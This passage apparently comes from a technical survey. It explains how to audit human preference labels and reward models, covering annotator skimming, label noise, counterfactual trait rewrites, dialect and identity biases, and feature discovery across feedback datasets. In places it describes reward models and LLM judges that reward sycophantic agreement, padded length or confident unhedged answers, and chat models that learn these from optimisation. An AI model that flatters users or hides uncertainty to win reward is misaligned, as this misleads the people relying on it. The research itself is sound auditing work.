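A caveat at the end of a response can help it only if the annotator reads that far. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three people per pair. The interface blurred all text except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path recorded what each person read. Annotators skipped more words towards the end of a response. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose.

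This could favour answers that open confidently and put their qualifications at the end, though the study did not measure confidence. An auditor with such records could check whether responses lose fewer votes for hedges in their last third than for hedges in their first sentence.

The records also help identify doubtful labels. Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses, or who read more slowly, disagreed with each other more often. How much of the text they covered made no difference to agreement, but this is only mildly reassuring, because annotators who all skip the same final caveat will agree with one another.

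### Repeated and planted pairs

Showing annotators the same pair twice tests how stable their judgments are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Ignoring ties, people who follow their usual preference four times in five would make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

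Unstable labels can bias a reward model even when the errors are random. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. The correlation between reward and length rose with the share of swapped labels, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels no longer carried any information.

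Showing annotators the same pair twice can't detect a steady bias, because an annotator who always picks the more confident answer will make the same choice both times. Reversing the order of the responses in the repeat, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did, exposes only a preference for one side of the screen.

Developers also plant questions with known answers among the real ones. Workers usually cannot tell them apart, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes using the answers to planted questions to estimate each worker's quality. Most planted questions test attention, which is not enough to detect a bias toward confident wording. In the experiment with mismatched responses, crowdworkers rated those responses below the proper ones more than 97% of the time, but workers recruited in the same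 way missed most of the factual errors. A planted pair that tests for this bias would contain a confident wrong answer and a hedged right one.

Another proposal, from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), is to have annotators rate specific qualities separately instead of giving one overall judgment. This may help them weigh accuracy properly. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, people who had first looked for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. But the assertive tone misled the same people when they answered a separate question about facts, so separate ratings still depend on how well annotators check the answers.

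### Differences between annotators

An average bias can hide large differences between people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) studied how annotators explain their labels on a different task. It describes one annotator who avoids absolute statements and often writes that something is "not clear". Such an annotator might judge a hedged answer more favorably than a colleague would, though the paper did not test this. Findings about one group of annotators also may not apply to another. The two analyses in *Who and What?* (2026) had only one effect of wording in common, and the paper urged caution about applying results from one dataset to another.

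The company that manages the annotators may also affect their labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators working through Scale AI mostly called one response clearly better, while those working through Translated, who handled the multilingual part, gave milder verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect the two groups of annotators were trained differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and the responses closer in quality.

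Wang and colleagues removed some of this variation when they cleaned the labels. For each pair, they kept the three judgments closest to each other, and they dropped the pair if even these differed too much. If three of five annotators find the plain answer better and the other two slightly prefer the hedged one, the cleaned data record a unanimous preference for the plain answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this filter partly explains the dataset's high agreement score, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

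### Strain that shifts many labels the same way

An annotator's judgment can also change from one hour to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged strain leads annotators to favour responses that validate distressed users immediately, unconditionally and with fewer hedges.

Suppose that 20% of the labels come from strained annotators, and that strain makes them 15 points more likely to pick the validating response. The validating response's win rate across the dataset then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Because the shift always goes the same way, collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove it. A win rate of 53% corresponds to 0.12 points of reward, and with β at 0.1 the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a validating response by about 3.3.

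The shift survives averaging even if the annotators come under strain independently of one another. If they share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing prompts, their judgments will also be correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure. The effective number of annotators is

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where N is the actual number, n the size of each group and ρ the correlation within a group. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48. If each gives one label, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is then about 7 points instead of 1.6, and nobody could see a shift of 3.

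A tired annotator who picks at random pulls every win rate towards 50%, which weakens all preferences and favours no style. Fatigue would favour confident answers if tired annotators relied on easy cues such as tone. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* similarly warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features.

To test the proposal, an auditor would need to know who gave each label and when, what that annotator had worked on before, and when the instructions changed. If nobody recorded annotators' exposure to distressing material, the share of sensitive prompts among each annotator's recent tasks could be used to estimate it. The auditor would then check whether preferences drift within a working session and whether many annotators shift at once, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

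No one has measured any of this, and the percentages above are illustrations. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it is about people who rank responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that compares three training stages of a Tülu 3 model on 200 prompts. The study would test whether their measures of style work, but it could not show that strain caused anything, especially because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training.

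### When only the labels are public

Public datasets rarely include the information these checks require. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available, annotator identities only sometimes, and work histories hardly ever. Each pair in the public HH-RLHF files contains only two transcripts, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

If an auditor finds that plain answers in a preference dataset beat equally good hedged ones 55% of the time, at least three patterns could explain it. Every annotator may lean slightly toward plain answers. One in ten may always choose them while the rest are indifferent. Or everyone may be even-handed in the first half of a session and pick the plain answer 60% of the time in the second half. A model would learn much the same preference from all three, but clearer instructions might fix the first, while the second calls for retraining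 a few people and the third for shorter sessions. In HH-RLHF, where some 20 workers supplied most of the labels, a few people could easily have produced such a bias.

Testing a reward model on held-out pairs would not expose the problem either, because the same people labelled those pairs, and a model that shares their bias will predict their choices well. But the texts are still available, so an auditor can take a few hundred pairs in which a plain answer beat a hedged one and have someone with time and sources check the facts. That would show how often the labellers preferred a confident mistake, even if their reasons are lost.

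## Rewriting one trait at a time to test a reward model

An auditor who cannot question the annotators can still experiment on a reward model trained on their labels. The auditor rewrites a response to have more of one trait, keeping everything else the same, and checks which version the reward model scores higher. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. A developer can train a small reward model for this test alone, or use a public one trained on the same data.

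A program can make pairs of responses that differ only in formatting by adding or removing bold type or bullets. Changing traits such as jargon or flattery requires rewriting the text, so in practice a language model does it, with instructions to change nothing else.

### What a rewrite adds to a count

If chosen responses contain more technical terms, labellers may like the terms themselves or the knowledgeable answers that tend to contain them. Scoring natural responses with a reward model does not separate these explanations, because the answers with more technical terms may also be more knowledgeable. In a good counterfactual pair, both versions contain the same knowledge and differ only in their technical terms, so only the terms can explain a difference in score.

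Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity to measure as an average treatment effect:

effect = average of [R(x, y with the trait) − R(x, y without the trait)]

Here R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and y is the response, with everything about it except the trait held fixed. The average can cover responses that originally had the trait, responses that lacked it, or both, and the results can differ. For example, adding a compliment to a plain answer might raise the score a lot, while removing one from an answer full of compliments might barely lower it.

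The experiment shows which traits change the reward model's score, but not whether the model learned those preferences from the labels. Most of the studies below have weaker evidence on where the preferences came from.

### Rewrites of rewrites

Language models rarely change only what they are told to change. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote those reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, and rewrote the others so that they did. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but GPT-4o also corrected the spelling without being asked. One misspelled review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it. An auditor comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points.

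The solution in *RATE* is to rewrite the text a second time to restore the trait, and then compare the two rewrites. With its initial vowel back and its spelling still correct, the review scored −5.6 again, so the estimated effect was zero. For a response that originally had the trait, the estimate is

R(rewritten to remove the trait, then to restore it) − R(rewritten to remove the trait)

If a response lacks the trait, the first rewrite adds it, the second removes it, and the auditor subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. The auditor does not use the original text's score. As Reber and colleagues misspelled more words, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of average scores both moved further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

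Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that GPT-4o is as likely to make an unintended change, such as correcting a mistake, when it adds the trait as when it removes it. The second is that these changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the trait is present. The first assumption fails if adding the trait also adds another, for instance if GPT-4o writes a list whenever it is asked for a more thorough answer.

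On several public reward models, the measured effect of length was much smaller with the double rewrite than with a comparison of averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. However, Singhal and colleagues found that optimising against a reward model can make answers much longer. Both findings can be true, because a rewriter that is allowed to change only the length has to pad the answer, whereas a chat model in training can add detail. If the reward model gives detailed answers higher scores, answers will grow even if padding doesn't raise the score.

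### Five traits, tested on models and people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to compare the preferences of reward models with those of people. They tested five traits:

- length, meaning more words without more substance;
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose;
- jargon, meaning unnecessary technical terms;
- sycophancy, meaning language that validates the user's view and echoes the user's wording;
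- vagueness, meaning many general statements in place of a few specific ones.

Each trait had 100 prompts. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy prompts were generated to express an opinion, such as asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness prompts were research questions about language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the trait, and then rewrote that version to weaken it. The two rewrites made up the pair.

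Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Crowdworkers judged four of the traits. The paper's authors judged vagueness because those questions required expertise. Unlike outside judges, though, the authors knew the study's aim.

The paper reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model picks the version with more of the trait. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. Miscalibration should ideally be zero, but skew should ideally match the human rate, because people may have good reasons to like a trait.

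The four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, had all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. On average, they gave these results:

| Trait | Reward models prefer more of it | Human majority prefers more of it | Model and majority disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
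| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the other rows and the overall average. Across the five traits, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

Structure has by far the largest skew and the lowest miscalibration, because people liked the lists too. An auditor who looked only at the reward models would have flagged the wrong trait. Jargon has little skew but high miscalibration, since the reward models chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time and people chose it only a fifth of the time. The models disagreed with people on more pairs than they would have by choosing the jargon version at random at the same rate, which would have produced disagreement on about 48% of pairs.

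Part of the 39.4% reflects disagreement among the human judges. The paper's agreement scores imply that, leaving out ties and fully split votes, the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time. When the majority on a pair is close to arbitrary, even an excellent reward model will often disagree with it. The overall rates are more reliable, since 100 noisy votes are enough to show that people prefer the longer version much less often than the models do.

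The result for vagueness may be partly due to structure, which these reward models strongly favour. In the paper's example, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague answer has eight headings, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". A second rewrite cannot cancel out this difference if it always accompanies vagueness.

The sycophancy rewrites made answers more agreeable but were not designed to make them endorse false claims, which may be why people were evenly divided. The result is therefore weak evidence about the harmful case, in which a response agrees with a user who is wrong.

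Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which preferred the more sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. Labels from such a judge would reward sycophancy much more than human labels would. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1 points.

### Tracing the preference to the data

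Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs to see whether the reward models had learned these preferences from their training data. When only one of the two responses was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Counting how often responses with a trait win can mislead, as the jargon figures show. In the training pairs, responses with jargon won slightly more often than they lost, but in the counterfactual pairs, where the jargon came without any extra expertise, people rejected it four times out of five. Labellers had probably been rewarding something that usually comes with jargon. The reward models' preference for jargon fell between these two rates, as one would expect if they had only partly separated jargon from expertise.

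Averaged across all five traits, the amount of the trait had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the counterfactual pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The paper concludes that reward models can turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences. This is plausible, but the study did not train a reward model on balanced data for comparison. Two of the four reward models, both from the GRM family, had also trained on over 600,000 other pairs before Skywork, so an imbalance in Skywork can't fully explain their preferences.

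### Adding pairs in which the trait loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with more data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the trait and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response and the labels unchanged. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per trait, and for some traits they mixed in a few hundred ordinary pairs.

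Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement came almost entirely from two traits:

| Trait | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
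| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The two increases are small enough to be chance, but the added pairs could also explain them. The response with the trait loses in every added pair, so the model learns to score the trait lower. This helps when the model picks responses with the trait more often than people do. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models' rates started at or below the human rate, so the added pairs moved them further from it. An auditor should measure people's preferences before adding such pairs, and stop once the model's rate matches theirs.

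When the researchers combined 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. The preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. The researchers did not train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on the final model is unknown.

### Translating responses into African American Language

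The same kind of test can reveal whether a reward model treats groups of people differently. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response, and translated the prompts and responses into AAL. One set of rules changed the grammar, such as by dropping "is" from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", and another changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. They then ran three tests on 17 reward models.

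The first test measured how often each model still scored the better response higher. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When the question about the PIN was in mainstream English, one model correctly preferred a refusal over the response "1234", but it preferred "1234" when the question and the refusal were in AAL.

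The second test compared the scores of the same response in the two varieties. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream English version higher, with a standardised difference (the average gap divided by the spread of the gaps) of 0.44 to 1.03. The third test kept the prompt in AAL and varied only the response. Every model again scored the mainstream response higher, so training a chat model against these reward models would teach it to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

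Whether that is a defect depends on what AAL speakers want. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is easier to judge, since nobody benefits when a reward model makes more mistakes about their texts.

The translations are the main reason to doubt these results. The pronunciation rules turned "remember" into "rememba", but also "diversity" into "divusity" and "make" into "mac". AAL speakers who judged earlier translations made with these rules found the meaning well preserved but rated the naturalness only 3 out of 5. The reward models may therefore have penalised strange spelling as well as dialect. Translating the AAL text back into mainstream English would not remove this problem, because only translation into AAL produces the odd spellings.

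Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets with mainstream English translations. On these, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no clear preference. These results seriously challenge the idea that reward models generally score AAL lower, although tweets without a prompt differ greatly from what these models were trained to score. A fair test would need prompts and responses written by AAL speakers.

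The loss of accuracy may have a simpler explanation. Mire and colleagues used a dialect classifier and found very little AAL in the preference data used to train these models. A reward model trained on few examples of a dialect may score it inaccurately even if no labeller marked it down. Comparing only the chosen and rejected responses would miss this, because the problem is missing data.

### Responses that begin with a statement of identity

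Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) made a much smaller change in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." before a response and left the rest unchanged. This requires no rewriting model, so there are no unintended edits to correct for.

Auto-influence and cross-influence measure how much an opening sentence affects a reward model's choices. For auto-influence, the model compares two copies of the same response with different opening sentences. An unbiased model would choose each copy half the time, so auto-influence is the distance from 50%. Cross-influence is the change in the model's accuracy when one opening sentence is added to the better response and another to the worse one. A model can have high auto-influence and low cross-influence if it consistently favours one sentence when the responses are otherwise identical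 but still ranks responses correctly when they differ in quality.

The case study used a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on Reddit's legal advice forum, where upvotes determined which comment counted as better. The model preferred a comment with "I am a woman." added at the start to the same comment without it 98.8% of the time. For "I am a man.", the figure was 90.5%. Without added sentences, the model's accuracy was 79%. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse comment lowered accuracy by 18 points, and adding it to only the better comment raised it by 9. "I am black." had similar effects, lowering accuracy by 15 points and raising it by 8.

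The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on each of four Reddit forums favoured "I am a woman." and generally favoured "I am black." over the other racial statements. Those trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where language models wrote the responses, preferred responses without any such statement and tended to favour "I am white." over "I am black."

To test whether the bias came from the base models, Kumar and colleagues had them compare the same responses before any preference training. The base models' preferences differed. Flan-T5 Large, for instance, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon 7B had the opposite preference. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models all had similar preferences. This is good evidence that the training data produced the bias, stronger than the evidence for the five traits above.

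It is unclear what in the data is responsible. People on a forum sometimes say who they are before giving advice, and these comments may earn more upvotes because they draw on personal experience. An auditor could check this by counting how often comments that begin with a personal statement win their comparisons.

The practical harm is also less direct than it looks from the numbers. The added sentence describes whoever is answering, so a chat model optimised against this reward model would be rewarded for saying that it is a woman, but not necessarily for treating women differently. Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen statements in front of the responses. Accuracy hardly fell, and a model trained this way with statements about gender also became less sensitive to statements about race.

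### When the user's identity is in the prompt

To test whether users are treated differently, the auditor has to change the prompt and keep the response fixed. If a response scores higher when the prompt says that the user is a man, the difference may be harmless, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes nothing in training. The bias matters if changing the prompt alters which responses score higher than others.

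In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found both effects in a Skywork reward model. The model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person, and the difference was larger for responses written for those prompts. The second effect does not cancel out. When they used this reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter chat model, the answers improved overall, but the differences in quality between groups grew. Few studies of this kind follow a bias from the reward model to the chat model.

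One solution is to score all the responses under the same prompt. A program swaps the gendered words in a response written for a male patient, so that "he" becomes "she", and the reward model scores the result alongside the responses written for a female patient. Any constant that the prompt adds to the scores then affects both groups equally.

They also separated prompts in which identity should not matter from those in which it should. Of 2,582 pairs of prompts, a language model placed 1,737 in the first group, such as requests for cooking instructions, and 379 in the second, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. For the other 466, either treatment was acceptable. Without this step, an auditor would count a correct answer about female filmmakers as evidence of bias.

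*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a newer study of dialect, also has the problem of comparing scores across prompts. It gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, with the same correct answer for both versions. Eight of the ten models scored the answer significantly higher for one variety, but the average difference was small and changed direction with the task. Scores were higher with standard English on problems about algorithms and with African American English on logic and planning. Because only the prompt changed, these differences may be shifts between prompts that training would ignore. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against a harmful bias, and it does not overturn the fall in accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured.

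### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model also inherits tendencies from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how long these last. They asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", more than those built on Gemma did, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

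They then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same pairs with the same settings. On the Skywork data, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. On another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. In the GRM family, whose training method is designed to preserve much of the base model, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs.

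An auditor who trains a single reward model from Llama might blame the labels for a preference that Llama already had. The risk is greatest with small datasets, which also take the least work to audit. Kumar and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing several base models before and after training. If all the models move toward the same preference, the data is the likely cause.

This comparison cannot rule out a tendency that the base models share and the data failed to remove. One way to check for this is to train another reward model on the same pairs with half of the labels swapped at random, because any preference it shows cannot come from the labels. Wu's experiment with swapped labels is a reason to try this, since reward correlated most strongly with length when the labels carried no information.

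### Traits that nobody thought to rewrite

A rewriting test covers only the traits on the auditor's list. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five that people had already complained about and tested them only on single questions in English. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models also favour the styles of particular language models and are sensitive to the order of answers, neither of which a test of those five traits would have detected.

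A language model can extend the list by reading pairs of responses and suggesting why one scored higher. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested such suggestions by adding the suggested trait to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should reduce its score. Doing both guards against some of the errors of a single rewrite. For example, if the rewriter improves every text, the first test succeeds but the second fails because the score doesn't fall.

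When GPT-4o suggested explanations, only 35 to 38% passed both tests, depending on the reward model. He et al. then trained smaller models to suggest explanations that pass, which raised the rate to between 38 and 48%. A trait that seems obvious to a reader is therefore only a hypothesis until it is tested, as is an annotator's own account of why a response was better.

Some traits are hard to isolate by rewriting. Turning a correction into agreement with a mistaken user changes both the tone and the truth of the answer, so the pair cannot show whether the reward model favors agreement or gives little weight to accuracy. The auditor would need four versions: a warm correction, a blunt correction, a warm agreement and a blunt agreement. Comparing warm with blunt versions shows the effect of tone, and comparing corrections with agreements with the same tone shows whether the reward model scores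 a true answer higher even when it contradicts the user.

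## Finding unexpected preferences in seven feedback datasets

Regressions on named traits and rewriting tests can only check for preferences an auditor already suspects. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the auditor to guess them in advance. The researchers look for the ways paired responses usually differ, name each difference, and then check which ones predict the labels.

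The researchers released the method in October 2025 and applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, the Tülu 3 mixture, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF and a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. PRISM contains conversations between a diverse group of 1,396 people and 21 models, often about contentious subjects, while PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because people may judge those responses by correctness, which the method is unlikely to detect.

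### From two responses to a named feature

An embedding model first turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives the difference between them, but in a form people can't read. For each dataset, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 32 features and rebuilds each difference from about four of them.

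A positive value means response A shows more of a trait, a negative value means response B does, and zero means they don't differ. Most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative values, so a zero could mean either that B shows more of the trait or that neither response has it. In the researchers' trials, these autoencoders also learned many traits twice, once for each response.

Autoencoders that interpret a language model's activations may need tens of thousands of features, but here 128 features predicted the votes no better than 32 and included more duplicates. On Community Alignment, though, going from 32 to 128 features raised the number of distinct ones from 24 to 72, so an auditor looking for unusual traits might accept the duplicates.

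To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs that activate it strongly and describes how the responses differ. It does this five times with different pairs, producing five candidate names. GPT-5 mini then tests each name on 300 other pairs, marking +1 if the name fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. A name's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the name with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation could be due to chance. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation.

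### The change in win rate

The last step relates each feature to the votes with a logistic regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·z + c·ℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient b describes how the feature relates to the vote when the responses are equally long. An increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds of A winning by exp(b).

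To get a more readable number, the researchers drop the pairs that don't differ in the feature and replace z with 1 if A shows more of it and 0 if B does. Writing σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the change in win rate is

average over pairs of [σ(a + b + c·ℓ) − σ(a + c·ℓ)]

For two equally long responses, a = −0.385 and b = 0.77 give 59.5% − 40.5%, or +19 points. This change compares A having the trait with B having it, so it counts the advantage twice. Since the researchers shuffled the order of the responses, a response with the trait wins about 50% of the time plus half the reported change. A change of +19 points therefore means a win rate of about 59.5%, and −31 points means about 34.5%.

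### Differences that exist before anyone votes

The first two steps don't use the annotators' votes. Movva and colleagues call the resulting features measurable preferences, since votes can reveal a preference only on traits in which the responses differ. If both responses to every prompt take a secular view, for example, the data can't show whether annotators care about religion. Movva and colleagues call the features that predict the votes expressed preferences.

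PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but produced different measurable preferences. PRISM sampled its responses from 21 models. Its features mostly describe whether a model answered and in what tone, for example whether it gave substantive information about abortion or mentioned being an AI. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and the features concern content, such as luxury, tradition, or practical steps rather than advice about mindset.

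A developer can run this check on unlabelled pairs and write new candidates before paying anyone to compare them. The list contains only what varies, so the developer has to compare it with the differences the dataset was supposed to include. The check can also miss rare differences. The rarest features in the published lists occur in about 1% of pairs, but in the experiment with injected lists, 100 of 71,600 pairs (about 0.14%) were enough to change a reward model's preference.

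### What the votes favoured

Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting did well in most datasets. Many other preferences were specific to one of them:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs that differ in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses Markdown headings, lists or bold | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
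| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The Markdown effect looks stronger here than in LMSYS's regression on Arena votes, where formatting mattered little once length was included. LMSYS also adjusted for the strength of the two models, but Movva and colleagues did not. If better models use more Markdown, part of the 19 points reflects their better answers.

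The penalty on uncertainty in HH-RLHF agrees with the earlier count of hedging words. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this penalty to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though the labellers may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

The dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment was harder to foresee. Three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject seemed unlikely. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. For instance, a user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got a response about renting or buying second-hand. The instruction to write answers with diverse values probably produced many such responses. But the dislike also varied with annotators' politics and country, so irrelevance may not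 fully explain it. A reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when the user has asked about it.

### Mixing datasets that disagree

Features from separately trained autoencoders don't correspond to one another, so to compare datasets, the researchers chose 12 general traits. For 10,000 random pairs per dataset, they had GPT-5 mini mark which response showed more of each trait. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but on PRISM it hurt a response's chances more than any other trait. Reddit's voters liked a critical stance that emphasised harms, but Community Alignment's annotators disliked it.

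These reversals may reflect different settings rather than disagreement about how a chatbot should behave. People wrote the Reddit comments for forums where a joke may be welcome, while PRISM encouraged conversations about subjects such as abortion and religion. However, developers often pool datasets, and the labels don't record the setting they came from.

When datasets are mixed, their proportions can determine whether the pooled labels reward refusal or compliance. A refusal wins about 34.5% of the time in Arena, while a refusal of a violent or illegal request wins about 57% of the time in HH-RLHF. If a mixture takes a share s of its refusal pairs from Arena and the rest from HH-RLHF, the overall win rate of refusing is 0.345s + 0.57(1 − s), which is 50% when s is about 0.31. With a larger share from Arena, the pooled labels reward compliance. This threshold is only illustrative because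 the two win rates don't cover exactly the same requests.

If a reward model can recognise the kind of conversation from the prompt, it might learn both preferences, and the chat model would then refuse in some settings and comply in others. If it can't, it would learn something close to the average. Movva and colleagues did not train a model on a mixture to see which happens.

### How much of the vote the features explain

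To test whether the features capture what matters to voters, the researchers predicted votes from all 32 features together and compared these predictions with those of a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair won by A gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair won by B. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | 32 features | Embedding difference | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
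|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The features predict the votes almost as well as the reward model does on Arena, but they miss most of the signal on HH-RLHF. A better autoencoder would recover only part of it, because most of the loss occurs before that step. Even the full embedding difference reaches only 0.647. One reason may be that it omits the prompt. Adding terms that combine prompt and response raised the figure to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

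The researchers also checked the features against explanations that Community Alignment's annotators had written for their choices, which had not been used to find the features. For 5,000 pairs, a GPT-5 judge checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the roughly four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four random inactive features. The high baseline suggests that some features are broad enough to fit many explanations. The judge also ignored whether the annotator liked or disliked the subject of a feature, so a match shows only that the annotator mentioned it. Annotators can also be wrong about why they made their choices, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed.

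Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted votes in five of the datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

### Relabelling a thousand Arena votes

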